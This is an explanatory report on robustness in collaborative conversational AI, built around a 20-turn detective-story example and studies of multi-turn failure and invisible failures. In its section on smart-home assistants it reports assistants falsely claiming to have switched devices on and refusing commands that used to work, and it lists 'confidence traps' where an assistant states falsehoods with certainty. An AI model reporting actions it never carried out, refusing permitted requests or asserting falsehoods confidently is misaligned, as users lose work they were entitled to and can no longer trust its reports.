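# Robustness failures in open-ended collaborative conversational AI

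## Collaborative assistants and what robustness means for them

A collaborative assistant is a conversational AI system that contributes to a shared piece of work, such as a story, a travel plan or a computer program, over several turns (messages from the user or the assistant). The work has no single right result, and users often find out what they want only while making it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini act as collaborative assistants when people write or plan with them. Such an assistant is robust if it continues to meet the user's stated requirements despite errors in the input, random variation in its own replies, and changes in the wording, order or length of the conversation.

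### How a language model produces a reply

Current assistants run on large language models, programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the conversation so far. The software picks one, a step called sampling, then adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely one.

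Sampling is the main reason the same input can yield different replies. If the model draws "ferry" instead of "office" early in a story, every later word continues a different text. Setting the temperature to 0 reduces this variation but doesn't eliminate it. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes sending one request about the physicist Richard Feynman to an open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 different texts. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The replies differed because computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, and that order changes with the number of other requests the server is handling. Fixing the order made all 1,000 replies match, but they took longer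 to compute. Developers who rent a model often can't change the temperature at all. AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, a page about a model Anthropic launched in June 2026, lists 1.0 as the only temperature the model accepts.

The other basic concept is the context window, which is all the text the model can draw on while generating a reply, including the reply itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that the input for each new turn contains the whole earlier conversation and the latest message. The largest windows in that documentation hold a million tokens. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* estimates that 200,000 tokens come to about 500 pages, so a 40-page story fits many times over. However, accuracy and recall fall as the text in the window grows, an effect Anthropic calls "context rot". In very long conversations, the software may also replace earlier turns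 with a summary, and the model then has no access to details the summary omits.

### Booking a table and writing a story

A task-oriented system fills in a known set of fields and carries out a defined action. For example, a user asks a restaurant's assistant for a table for four on Friday. The assistant asks what time, the user says eight, and the assistant confirms the booking. The job is over once the fields are full, and anyone can check the booking against the request.

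Suppose a user tells a collaborative assistant that the first scene of a detective story feels flat. The assistant suggests moving it from an office to a ferry in fog and drafts six lines. The user keeps the ferry, drops the fog, and decides that the narrator is afraid of water. This detail came from the exchange, not from a field defined beforehand, and the rest of the story has to be consistent with it.

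*Hallmarks of Human-Machine Collaboration* (Kozierok, Aberdeen et al., 2021) makes the same distinction between creative work and tasks such as scheduling, setting alarms or turning on lights. Creative work has no single correct solution and often no obvious point of completion, which partly explains why robustness is harder to achieve there. *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations* (Cila, 2022) approaches the difference through the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that collaborators commit to a joint activity, respond to each other's intentions and actions, and stand ready to support each other. Two flatmates who agree that one will vacuum before work and the other will mop in the evening have what Bratman calls "prepackaged cooperation", which falls short of collaboration because neither adjusts to what the other does along the way. That level of coordination is about enough for booking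 a table but not for writing a story together.

The detective story is the running example. It takes 20 turns, with the user writing the odd-numbered ones. In turn 3 the user decides that the narrator is left-handed. In turn 5 the user adds that the narrator's sister must not appear before chapter three, because the plot depends on her late arrival. In turn 9 the user declares the opening paragraph finished and asks the assistant not to change it. The user and the assistant spend the remaining turns drafting and revising the chapters.

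These are requirements, which must hold however the conversation goes. One is a fact, one is a rule about timing, and one is text that must stay unchanged. The requirements don't fix the murderer, the weather or the style. A reader can check all three without judging the story's quality. For example, the assistant has failed if the narrator fires a revolver with the right hand in turn 14 and nothing in the plot explains it.

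### Defining robustness

Researchers define robustness in many ways, and the broadest definitions are of little use to a tester. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on assessing robustness under the EU's AI Act, cites a standard for neural networks that describes robustness as the ability to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances", which no system could do. The paper instead proposes calling a system robust to a particular kind of small input change if its performance stays similar under that change. Someone still has to specify which changes count and what "performance" means.

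*LANTERN* (2026), a study of language models on noisy and altered inputs, partly defines robustness for open-ended work. A model generating text freely is robust if it preserves the key information and keeps to the intended task, whereas a model choosing from a fixed set of options is robust if it still chooses the correct one. In the detective story, the key information is the user's stated requirements. The narrator should be left-handed every time, even if the user misspells "narrator", mentions the sister before the left hand, digresses for ten turns about ferry timetables, or restarts the conversation with the same first message.

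Robustness is different from average quality. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, separate the two by running the same task many times and scoring each run from 0 to 100. For N runs with scores S₁ to S_N they compute:

- average performance = (S₁ + … + S_N) / N
- aptitude = the 90th percentile of the scores
- unreliability = the 90th percentile minus the 10th percentile

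One assistant might score 70 in all ten runs, while another scores 100 in seven and 0 in three. Both average 70, but the first has an unreliability of 0 and the second has an unreliability of 100. A writer who gets one of the three bad runs doesn't benefit from the good average.

Unreliability in this sense captures only the effect of chance. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats consistency (repeated runs under identical conditions) and robustness (performance under changed conditions) as separate dimensions, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adopts the same distinction. Testers need it because, without repeated runs of the unchanged conversation, they can't tell whether a reworded message caused a failure or the failure would have happened anyway. The distinction matters much less to a user such as a writer, who has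 only one conversation, in which the assistant either keeps the detail about the narrator's left hand or doesn't. This is a good reason to count chance among the things a robust assistant must withstand.

One of Rabanser and colleagues' robustness measures divides accuracy on reworded instructions by accuracy on the original ones and caps the result at 1. An assistant that gets the detail about the narrator's left hand right in only 40% of runs, whatever the wording, would score a perfect 1, so a robustness score should be reported with the baseline accuracy.

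Many researchers study both natural and adversarial changes in the data under the name of robustness. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, distinguishes the two, defining adversarial changes as those designed to make the model fail. Rabanser and colleagues leave attacks out, and treating security as a separate subject is more practical for a collaborative assistant. A user who pastes in hasty, misspelled notes is varying the input naturally. If a stranger has hidden an instruction in those notes to make the assistant leak the manuscript, the builder needs different tests and defenses, because an attacker will search for the worst possible input.

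Robustness does not require an assistant to produce the same output each time. Ten drafts of chapter two with ten different suspects can all satisfy every requirement. Rabanser and colleagues note that taking the same path on every run may be less desirable in open-ended creative work, and suggest omitting their measure of this where it does not fit. Consistency can also hide failure. Their score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Four successes in five runs give 0.36, while five successes and no successes both give 1. An assistant that wrongly makes the narrator right-handed in every draft would therefore get a perfect consistency score.

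### The Hallmarks framework

"Hallmarks of Human-Machine Collaboration", which predates ChatGPT, is the most detailed attempt to describe robustness for creative collaboration. MITRE, a US non-profit research organization, wrote it for the Communicating with Computers program of DARPA, the US defense research agency. Research teams in the program built systems that wrote stories, composed music, stacked blocks with a human partner and explored the molecular biology of cancer. Because these tasks had no answer key, MITRE listed features that an evaluator could observe in logs, surveys and direct tests.

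The features, or hallmarks, fall under eight properties. Successful collaboration is the overall aim, and the other seven contribute to it:

- robustness
- mutual contribution of meaningful content
- consistent human engagement
- context-awareness
- provision of rationale, meaning that the machine can expose its reasoning and sources
- habitability, meaning that people easily learn which words and gestures the machine can act on
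- use of elementary concepts to teach and learn new ones

Kozierok, Aberdeen and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Open-Ended Human-Computer Collaboration Systems*, warn against adding up hallmarks into a single score, because some matter more than others and their value depends on the work. They also acknowledge that evaluators may disagree and that nobody has formally validated the framework, so it works best as a list of things to look for.

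Robustness has fifteen hallmarks in three parts. The right-hand column applies each to the detective story.

| Hallmark | What it requires | In the detective story |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliable software and content** | | |
| RO-1 | No crashes, hangs or resets | All 20 turns run without a restart |
| RO-2 | Every expected capability works | The user can export the chapters |
| RO-3 | Consistent content | The narrator stays left-handed |
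| RO-4 | Appropriate actions | A request to edit chapter two changes chapter two |
| **Understanding varied communication** | | |
| RO-5 | Correct interpretation of the user | "Cut the last bit" removes a paragraph, not a chapter |
| RO-6 | Different phrasings of similar requests | "No sister till three" works as well as a full sentence |
| RO-7 | Output that the user readily understands | The user can tell which lines are new |
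| RO-8 | Output in suitable forms | A timeline of the murder appears as a diagram |
| RO-9 | Correct interpretation of several forms of input | A photographed page of notes is usable |
| RO-10 | Accepted inputs that cover every function | The user can ask in words for any edit the software can make |
| **Moving past misunderstandings** | | |
| RO-11 | Coping with errors in the input | "Left-hadned" still settles the matter |
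| RO-12 | Repair by the machine, or support for the user's repair | Once the user objects, the sister leaves chapter one and stays out |
| RO-13 | Helpful error messages | The assistant names the file it could not open |
| RO-14 | Clarifying questions when needed | The assistant asks whether "she" is the sister or the widow |
| RO-15 | Good answers when the user asks for clarification | The assistant explains what it meant by "a second alibi" |

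Most of the work in the first part is now ordinary software engineering. When Rabanser and colleagues injected faults such as failed logins and broken tool calls into tasks given to 15 models, most models performed nearly as well as they did without the faults. Consistent content (RO-3) is the exception. The sentence in turn 3 that makes the narrator left-handed is in the context window, but the model only assigns probabilities to the next token, and nothing in that procedure guarantees that new text will agree with that sentence.

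Language models have changed the second part most. In an early version of Aesop, an animation system from the program, a user wanted a woman sitting on a bench next to a tree, but no sentence would make the figure sit down. A user of the music system MUSICA asked for a half note to go up an octave and got a reply that began with a line of parser code. Evaluators of Bob, the biology system, had to check separately whether it handled a command, an indirect question and a two-step question. A current model handles all of these requests easily.

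An assistant can accept every phrasing more easily than it can respond equally well to each. A 2026 study by Romanou and colleagues, which *perturber* (2026) summarizes, found that changes such as typos and rewording lowered models' accuracy by up to 12%, and that a single kind of change reversed the ranking of two models in 63% of cases. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) argues instead that robustness largely comes with competence at the task, and that different kinds of change act like interchangeable noise. Laban and Hayashi offer some support for this. When they rephrased instructions as a list of points, models kept about 95% of their original performance on average, and the smallest models lost the most. But Rabanser and colleagues, whose tests include models from 2026, still found large differences between models in sensitivity to rewording. The problem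 is smaller than it was, but it remains, and all of these results come from tasks that can be scored far more clearly than a story.

The gain in understanding has a drawback, which Kozierok and colleagues foresaw in general terms. A system that accepts too broad a range of input may give its users too little guidance. MUSICA's parser message was ugly, but it made it clear at once that the instruction had failed. When a language model mishandles an instruction, it usually returns fluent prose, so the user has to notice the failure unaided.

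That makes the third part of the list the most important today, and also the least solved. Spelling errors (RO-11) seldom cause trouble any more, and Bob already answered a question about a "transcriptoin factor" correctly. Kozierok and colleagues let a system satisfy RO-11 in several ways, including guessing what the user meant and carrying on. Guessing is sensible for a typo but risky for a missing requirement. Bob handled such a case better. When a researcher asked what regulates MEK, it first asked which of two proteins the name referred to.

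Language models have done badly at asking clarifying questions (RO-14) and at repair (RO-12). Laban and Hayashi ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models, comparing tasks given all at once with the same tasks revealed piece by piece. In the gradual version, the models tended to assume the missing details, commit to an early answer and fail to recover. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, and unreliability more than doubled. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures are probably out of date. The weakness may well persist in newer models, since Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in overall reliability across 24 months of releases, up to mid-2026, though they tested web research and customer service, not writing.

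None of the fifteen robustness hallmarks requires the machine to leave approved work, such as the finished opening paragraph, unchanged. RO-3 and RO-4 partly address this, as does a context-awareness hallmark about contributions that build from turn to turn. Aesop and MUSICA edited a scene or a score through specific commands, but a language model can regenerate a whole chapter to change one line. Any later turn could therefore alter the paragraph from turn 9.

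## Why open-ended collaboration is harder than search, scheduling or device control

A request to schedule a meeting has four fields: date, time, length and attendees. Requests to find a bus or switch on a light have their own fields. A request for help writing a detective story has no such list, which causes much of the difficulty of open-ended collaboration.

### Tracking a meeting request

Suppose the user writes, "Set up a meeting with Priya and Tom on Thursday." The assistant fills in the attendees and the date, finds no time and asks for one. The user answers, "Three in the afternoon, for half an hour," which supplies the length as well. When the assistant shows the complete request, the user changes the day to Friday. After each of the user's three messages, the fields should read:

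| User's message | Date | Time | Length | Attendees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Thursday | empty | empty | Priya, Tom |
| Second | Thursday | 15:00 | 30 minutes | Priya, Tom |
| Third | Friday | 15:00 | 30 minutes | Priya, Tom |

Researchers call the upkeep of this record dialogue state tracking. Allen, Galescu and colleagues (2020) explain in *Conversational Agents for Complex Collaborative Tasks* that the short list of fields makes a system robust. Any phrase that can name a day goes into the date field, whatever surrounds it, so even an ungrammatical or half-heard sentence can yield the right value. A system can also keep track of more than one interpretation. If a caller to a bus-information line might have said either "City Hall" or "Seaton Mall", the system can give each a probability and ask the caller to confirm the more likely one.

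The usual measure of tracking is joint goal accuracy, the share of user turns after which every field is correct. If the assistant misses the change to Friday, 11 of the 12 entries in the table are still correct, but joint goal accuracy is only two out of three. This strictness makes sense because a meeting on the wrong day is useless even if the guest list is correct.

Small error rates per field add up quickly under this measure. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *How Robust R U?*, tested TripPy, a tracker built on the language model BERT. On written conversations about hotels, trains and restaurants in Cambridge, it got 97.38% of individual fields right but all of them right on only 54.27% of turns. That is the result we would expect from about 23 independent fields at that accuracy, whereas the meeting's four fields would all be right about 90% of the time. On recorded conversations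 about San Francisco, accuracy per field fell to 72.08% and joint goal accuracy to 0.43%. TripPy, which had learned from written conversations about a different city, also did badly on transcripts typed by hand, so speech recognition caused only part of the drop.

### Testing robustness against known answers

The standard robustness test for such systems is to change the user's words, work out what the fields should now contain, and check whether the tracker still fills them correctly. For *RADDLE*, a set of tests for task-oriented systems, Peng, Li and colleagues (2020) paid online workers to paraphrase user messages, lengthen them, shorten them or add typos. The workers had to keep the field values, so the original answers still applied. To imitate speech errors, the team turned the text into synthetic audio, added noise and ran it through a speech recognizer, which got about 30% of the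 words wrong. The best of their three models, SOLOIST, had a joint goal accuracy of 53.17% on the original wording. This fell to 40.27% with paraphrases, 36.81% with speech errors and 22.73% with typos. In a separate reminder task full of names new to the model, it scored 69.05%, although simple text matching would have come close to 100%.

Artificial changes to test messages can understate how much real speech lowers a model's accuracy. *Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Task-Oriented Dialog* (Liu, Takanobu and colleagues, 2020) introduces LAUG, a toolkit that alters single words, paraphrases whole messages, simulates speech recognition errors, and adds hesitations or self-corrections such as "Liverpool, sorry I mean Cambridge". The paper scores models by F1, which penalizes both missed and wrongly detected information. BERT fell from 93.40 on the original text to 82.35 with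 simulated recognition errors, and to 65.22 on 240 requests that real people had spoken. The toolkit applied one kind of change at a time, but a real speaker may hesitate, choose an unusual phrase and be misheard in the same sentence. Training BERT on altered examples raised its score to 89.86 on simulated recognition errors but only to 69.12 on real speech.

Comparing average scores before and after a change has a further weakness. A tracker could fail on one half of the original messages and on the other half of the reworded ones, and the average wouldn't move. Cho, Sankar and colleagues (2021), in *Know Thy Strengths*, therefore count a case only if the tracker gets it right both before and after the change. Their toolkit, CheckDST, gave these percentages for TripPy and a version of SOLOIST:

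| Test | TripPy | SOLOIST |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording alone | 62.3 | 54.8 |
| Right before and after paraphrasing | 36.2 | 44.5 |
| Right before and after hesitations and self-corrections | 27.7 | 38.5 |
| Right before and after a switch to unseen names | 16.5 | 10.7 |

TripPy does better than SOLOIST on the original wording but worse when people phrase things differently. It does better on unseen names because it can copy them from the conversation, while SOLOIST has to generate them.

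The scores are out of date, since these models were tiny by current standards. The method is still sound, but it relies on knowing exactly what the fields should contain for every altered message, which a tester can't take for granted in creative work. Even when swapping Cambridge for Liverpool changes the correct answer, the tester can write down the new one beforehand.

### What the detective story changes

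Now suppose a tester adds typos to the user's request for a new first scene, and the assistant sets it in a lighthouse instead of on a ferry. The lighthouse isn't wrong, whatever caused the change. The tester can still check the user's three requirements, but these cover a small part of what the user cares about. A chapter could satisfy all of them and still be too dull to keep.

Often the user couldn't have said at the start what a correct answer would be. Allen and colleagues describe a real exchange in which an office visitor asks the price of first-class postage to Mexico. The administrator doesn't know, and eventually asks whether the visitor wants the price or just wants to mail the letter. The visitor wants to mail it, so the administrator puts a charge slip on it and leaves the price to the post office. Most of the conversation went into finding out the visitor's goal. A system with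 fields for destination and postage class would have looked up a price the visitor didn't need.

Some messages don't fit into fields. In another of their examples, a user of a system that models food shortages in Sudan asks what would happen if 2019 were an El Niño year. A tracker could store "2019" under year and "El Niño" under weather and still fail to record that the user wants to compare the new forecast with the previous one. "What if the sister knew all along?" is the same kind of message. It proposes a different reading of everything written so far, and the user may drop the idea two turns later.

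A system can still track changing goals to some extent. Allen and colleagues built their systems around tracking goals as the partners adopt, put aside, return to, abandon or complete them. The food model and Bob, the biology system, ran on the same general software. However, each also needed specialized software for its subject, such as crop simulations or protein databases, and no equivalent exists for working out what should come next in a detective story.

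The state of the story is also much harder to read than a row of four fields. When the user moves the meeting to Friday, "Friday" replaces "Thursday", but when the user drops the fog from the ferry scene, the foggy draft stays in the context window with the rejection and the new draft. The model has to work out which passages still count. It also has to work out what a new message refers to. In a transport-planning system that Allen and colleagues discuss, "Let's send the helicopter to Bath instead" could mean instead of sending it to another city, instead of sending a truck to Bath, or instead of flying people straight back. "Make her angrier instead" is ambiguous in the same way when the story has two women and four drafts of their quarrel.

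Most of what a scheduling assistant needs to know is in a calendar and an address book. A story written with a user might call for ferry timetables, the symptoms of a particular poison, or how a left-handed person reloads a revolver, and the assistant's builder can't list these subjects in advance. The builder also can't treat all variation between drafts as a fault, as they could if a booking landed on Thursday in one run and Friday in another. A score for how closely drafts resemble each other would mix welcome differences, such as a new suspect, with harmful ones, such as a left-handed narrator who becomes right-handed.

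Errors also last longer in open-ended collaboration. If the narrator fires with the right hand in turn 14, that scene becomes part of the input for turn 16. The model then has two conflicting accounts of the narrator's hand to continue from, and the wrong one is more recent. In scheduling, a wrong date is in a single field, which the assistant can show the user before acting on it.

### How errors add up

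Length alone makes a large difference. Suppose that each turn has a 2% chance of introducing a failure, and that failures are independent, meaning that a failure on one turn makes a failure on another neither more nor less likely. The chance that n turns all go well is 0.98ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.98ⁿ:

- for a 3-turn task, 1 − 0.98³ ≈ 6%
- for a 20-turn task, 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%
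- for a 20-turn task in which the partners repair 80% of failures, 1 − 0.996²⁰ ≈ 8%

In the last case, four failures in five are repaired, which reduces the rate of unrepaired failures from 2% to 0.4% per turn. This has the same effect as making every turn five times less likely to fail. The 2% is illustrative, not measured, and it includes the user's mistakes. If only the assistant's ten turns can fail, the 33% chance of at least one failure falls to 18%.

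The repair figure is optimistic for a story, because users can't repair failures they don't notice. If they notice half of the failures and repair 80% of those, the chance that at least one goes unrepaired over the 20 turns is about 21%.

Real conversations also violate the independence assumption. Allen, Miller and colleagues recorded this in *A Robust System for Natural Spoken Dialogue*, a study of TRAINS-95, a route planner from the mid-1990s. Sixteen students each planned five sets of train routes, using speech for some and a keyboard for others. The speech recognizer got about 30% of words wrong, yet the students met the stated goals in 73 of the 80 tasks. All seven failures involved speech. In four of them, the planner misrecognized the rejection of a route as acceptance. It then treated the student's corrections as requests to extend the route, and extended it past its destination.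 In the other three, the student misread what the system had done and stopped, believing the task was complete.

After such a mistake, the chance of failure on the next turn rises above 2%, and repair becomes less likely because the system misreads the repair too. The rate may also climb as the text grows, because of the loss of accuracy that Anthropic calls context rot. If it rose evenly from 2% on the first turn to 6% on the twentieth, the chance of at least one failure would be about 56%.

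Clustering can also lower the share of conversations that contain a failure. If nine conversations in ten have a failure rate of 0.5% per turn and the tenth has a rate of 15.5%, perhaps because the user and the assistant misunderstood each other early on, the average is still 2%, but only about 18% of 20-turn conversations contain a failure. Those in the worst tenth average about three failures each. A builder therefore has to test whole conversations to learn how many users will have a bad one and how bad it will be, because the average rate per turn doesn't show either.

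### Constrained assistants fail too

Constrained assistants are not reliable either. *It's Not Under the Lamppost* (Doran and Dahl, 2024) examines 845 requests that volunteers made to commercial assistants, including Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant. Doran and Dahl later put the same requests to ChatGPT and Google's Bard (now Gemini). Asked "is this monday or tuesday", one assistant answered that it was 2:50 p.m. and that many people consider that the afternoon. A request to "set his alarm for 2pm" produced an alarm named "his". On questions that depended on negation, pronouns, comparisons and similar constructions, the conventional assistants were wrong about as often as they were right, after more than a decade on the market. The chatbots answered correctly nearly twice as often. But when Doran and Dahl also counted partial answers, useful search results and sensible follow-up questions,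 the best conventional assistant did about as well as the chatbots.

The volunteers were looking for weak spots, so these figures don't describe ordinary use. Many of the requests were also questions rather than commands. Doran and Dahl excluded requests that the speech recognizer got wrong, so mishearing doesn't explain the results. The results show that a short list of possible actions does little to limit what people say. Users may have hidden this weakness by adapting to it. When a request fails, people try simpler wording until something works, so the company's logs fill with simple requests.

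Amazon and Google have since rebuilt their home assistants around large language models, creating a poorly controlled natural experiment. The new assistants should understand more. In Google's announcement *Gemini for Home*, a user upstairs mentions being about to cook and asks for the lights by the stove, and the assistant turns on the kitchen lights downstairs. Google also promises that the assistant will handle commands with exceptions. Consumer Reports found Amazon's Alexa+ much better at understanding people than the old Alexa.

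Reports from autumn 2026 suggest that this made the simplest tasks less reliable for some users. In September, *Gemini's rough patch with smart home controls has spread to Android Auto* (Horne, 2026) described smartwatch users whose assistant claimed to have switched lights and air conditioners when nothing had happened. Google said it had fixed the fault, but some drivers then found Gemini refusing commands that had worked before. *Gemini acting funny?* (Diaz, 2026) reported a large update for the struggling home assistant in October. mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026) described giving up on Alexa+ after a week and complained that Amazon had spoiled what used to work well. The old Alexa had been useful for lights, timers and alarms without needing to be profound.

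In November, *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands* (Keverenge, 2026) called lights and timers "recurring headaches" in Google's system as Gemini replaced the older Assistant. *Gemini for Home is botching simple Spotify requests* (Steele, 2026) described a user who asked for the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" and got an album called "Live in the Yellow Submarine", three months after an update meant to improve music recognition. *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats, and fixes* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that by November 25 Google had finished speeding up common home commands and had fixed bugs in follow-up requests, and that some users were starting to like the assistant more.

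These press reports and complaints don't include failure rates, and people whose lights turn on as usual rarely write about it. The old systems weren't consistently reliable either. The Consumer Reports reviewer had found the old Alexa increasingly buggy and had started moving devices off it years earlier. Some households probably lost reliability, but we can't tell from the reports how many, or whether the fault was in the language model or the software connecting it to the lamps.

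Even so, they are evidence that switching on a light is not easy for every assistant. The narrowness of the task helps only if the developer makes use of it. Because a lamp is either on or off, the developer can have the software check its state before the assistant reports success, but no sensor can check whether a chapter of a detective story succeeds.

### Open tasks that forgive errors

In open-ended work, a partner can often put a mistake to use, an advantage that the compounding calculation leaves out. Kozierok and colleagues reproduce a story that a person wrote with an early text generator, about a patient and a doctor. The generator added an unexpected line in which a character promised to "take care of Furble tomorrow". The person made Furble the doctor's name for the patient's tumor, and the patient was outraged. A more predictable suggestion would probably have made a duller story.

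Something similar happened in TRAINS-95. A user rejected a route and asked to go through Cincinnati, but the recognizer turned "no" into "now" and missed "Cincinnati". The planner interpreted this as a request to avoid two cities with delays and offered a different route. The user accepted it and forgot about Cincinnati, whereas a wrong name on a meeting invitation rarely leads to an acceptable result.

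So the same rate of odd or mistaken replies does less harm in a story than in a booking, and the 2% per turn should count only failures that matter to the user. But a writer who welcomes an unplanned character may still be furious if the sister turns up in chapter one. The user also can't make use of an oddity without noticing it, and a revolver in the wrong hand is easier to miss than Furble was.

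### Differences of kind and of degree

Most differences between the meeting and the story are of degree. A family planning a three-week trip with an assistant also builds up a long record, needs knowledge that nobody listed in advance and suffers from early mistakes. Even in TRAINS-95, where the destinations were fixed, one misheard word could ruin the rest of the conversation. Unusual phrasing causes trouble in all of these tasks. A builder can reduce these problems by making the story more like a booking. For example, the builder could store the narrator's left hand, the sister's arrival and the approved paragraph as fields outside the conversation and check them after every turn. Joint goal accuracy would then apply to those three requirements much as it does to a date and a time.

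Open-ended collaboration differs in kind from search, scheduling and device control because it has no answer key, its goals form during the work, and some variation is valuable. Adding fields to the stored requirements doesn't remove these differences, because a complete list of what the user wants doesn't exist until the story is finished, and perhaps not even then. A test of stored requirements can show that the assistant respected what the user had already decided, but the user still has to judge whether the ferry was a good idea.

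## How often conversations go wrong and how much goes unnoticed

A test can only cover failures that someone has thought of, so builders should study real conversations before designing tests. Complaints, thumbs-down ratings and abandoned chats are easy to collect, but they don't reveal failures that the user never notices, such as a story's narrator firing a gun with the wrong hand. To find those, someone has to read conversations that seemed to go well and compare what the user asked for with what the assistant wrote. Two large studies from 2026 used language models to do most of this reading.

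### Failures without a complaint

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) annotated 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of anonymized ChatGPT chats from 2023 and 2024. WildChat users let researchers publish their chats in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. The study found a failure in 63% of the conversations. In 79% of those, the failure was invisible, meaning the user gave no overt sign of a problem.

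Three models (GPT-5.4 and two versions of Claude) first annotated each conversation separately, marking about 60 signals, such as a factual error or a user repeating a request. Claude Opus 4.6 then used these signals to decide whether the conversation contained a visible failure, an invisible one, both or neither. It also sorted the invisible failures into eight types, and one conversation could have several types.

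| Type | What happens | In the detective story |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence trap | The assistant states something false with certainty and the user accepts it | The user builds the inquest on invented symptoms of a poison |
| Silent mismatch | A competent reply serves a different goal from the user's, and neither partner remarks on it | The user wants more tension and gets more description |
| Drift | The conversation loses its connection to the original goal | Chapter two turns into a history of ferries |
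| Death spiral | The assistant keeps producing much the same output despite new requests | The fog returns in every draft |
| Contradiction unravel | The assistant reverses an earlier statement without acknowledging it | The sister is the elder in turn 6 and the younger in turn 12 |
| Walkaway | The user leaves with the problem unsolved and no complaint | The user stops after turn 12, still without an ending |
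| Partial recovery | The partners correct an error but don't fully reach the goal | The sister leaves chapter one, but her luggage stays |
| Mystery failure | The goal goes unmet and no other type explains why | The user can't use the chapter, for no obvious reason |

The overall failure rate depends heavily on what counts as a failure. The first version of the paper, from March 2026, used a single annotating model and counted only conversations tagged as failing to meet the user's goal. It found that 18% of 168,563 WildChat conversations failed. The invisible share of failures was almost the same, at 78%.

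That share depends on conversation length, however. In the first version's sample, 63.5% of conversations consisted of one user message and one reply. A user who leaves after one reply has no later message in which to object, so almost any failure will be invisible. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at conversations with several user messages, the invisible share fell to 50%, a more useful figure for collaborative work. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes a turn-by-turn annotation of 109 conversations, in which more than half of the user messages at later turns of long conversations contained feedback on the assistant's replies.

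### Quiet failures in stories, loud ones in software

Silent mismatches are unusually common in creative writing, while visible failures are concentrated in software development. Faulty code often crashes or fails a test, and many of the people who ask for code are experts who notice mistakes and object to them. A scene in a story has no such check, so if the user wants more tension and gets more description, the result is still competent prose. A user who is still working out what the story should be may think the description is a good idea. Sometimes it is a good idea, and the annotating model was wrong to record a failure.

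Both versions of the paper suggest that failures in creative writing are often plausible text that misses the user's aim. The label "silent mismatch" for these failures is less certain. In the first version, creative writing stood out for drift and mystery failures instead. Drift and silent mismatch overlap, since in both the assistant pursues something the user didn't ask for. Annotators also agreed poorly on drift, with a kappa of 0.32 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

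Users may also scrutinize polished work less. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examines 9,830 conversations with Claude, about an eighth of which produced a document, an app, code or a similar artifact. In those, users were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal than in the other conversations, but 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context and 3.7 points less likely to check facts. Anthropic offers other explanations too, such as users checking the work outside the conversation by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague.

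Who notices a failure also depends on the user. For *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), models annotated about 27,000 WildChat conversations and rated each user's skill with AI. The table combines the paper's percentages into counts per 100 conversations:

| | Most skilled users | Least skilled users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 64 | 24 |
| Failure visible | 38 | 3 |
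| Failure invisible | 14 | 21 |

The remaining conversations with failures contained both visible and invisible ones. Skilled users had more failures overall, probably in part because they attempted harder tasks. A company that counted complaints would conclude that its least skilled users had almost no trouble, although those users had more invisible failures than skilled users did. The contrast is partly circular, because users are rated as more skilled if they refine and question replies, which also makes failures visible.

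### Old requests, new models

Potts and Sudhof tested whether newer models still fail in these ways by giving single-turn requests from the old conversations to models from 2026 and annotating the replies. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%.

This is far more improvement than the paper's first version suggested. In that version, Claude Opus reviewed 1,044 failed conversations and judged that 94% of the failures would probably persist with a more capable model. That sample also included longer conversations, so the rerun doesn't strictly refute the forecast, but the result is still a good reason to test new models directly instead of asking a model to predict their failures.

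Most of the remaining failures were invisible, but this was almost inevitable because the rerun had no user to react to the new replies. Over-delivery, or giving the user more than the request called for, rose from 17.2% to 27.9%. However, agreement on over-delivery was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.10, so the size of the increase is very uncertain. Over-delivery can create extra work in a collaboration. For example, a writer who asks for six new lines and gets a rewritten chapter has to check the whole chapter for unwanted changes.

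The rerun also leaves out most of what makes collaboration hard. Single requests can't show whether a model still follows a requirement from 15 turns earlier or damages a paragraph the user has already approved. The drop to under 10% is strong evidence that models have become better at answering isolated requests, but it doesn't measure how often a story written over 20 turns goes wrong today.

### Friction in current conversations

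A more recent Stanford study, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), examined 249,834 whole conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, sampled between April 25 and May 9, 2026. Anthropic ran the analysis with Clio, a tool in which models label each conversation and group similar ones into clusters. To protect users' privacy, the researchers received statistics about the clusters and never saw the conversations.

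They looked for friction, which they define as any event that impedes or slows a user's progress toward a goal, and found it in 49.7% of conversations. Friction and failure overlap, but either can occur without the other:

| | Progress slows | Progress doesn't slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Something goes wrong** | The user finds the sister in chapter one and spends two turns getting her out | The narrator fires with the right hand and the user writes on |
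| **Nothing goes wrong** | The assistant asks whether "she" is the sister or the widow | The user accepts a draft that meets every requirement |

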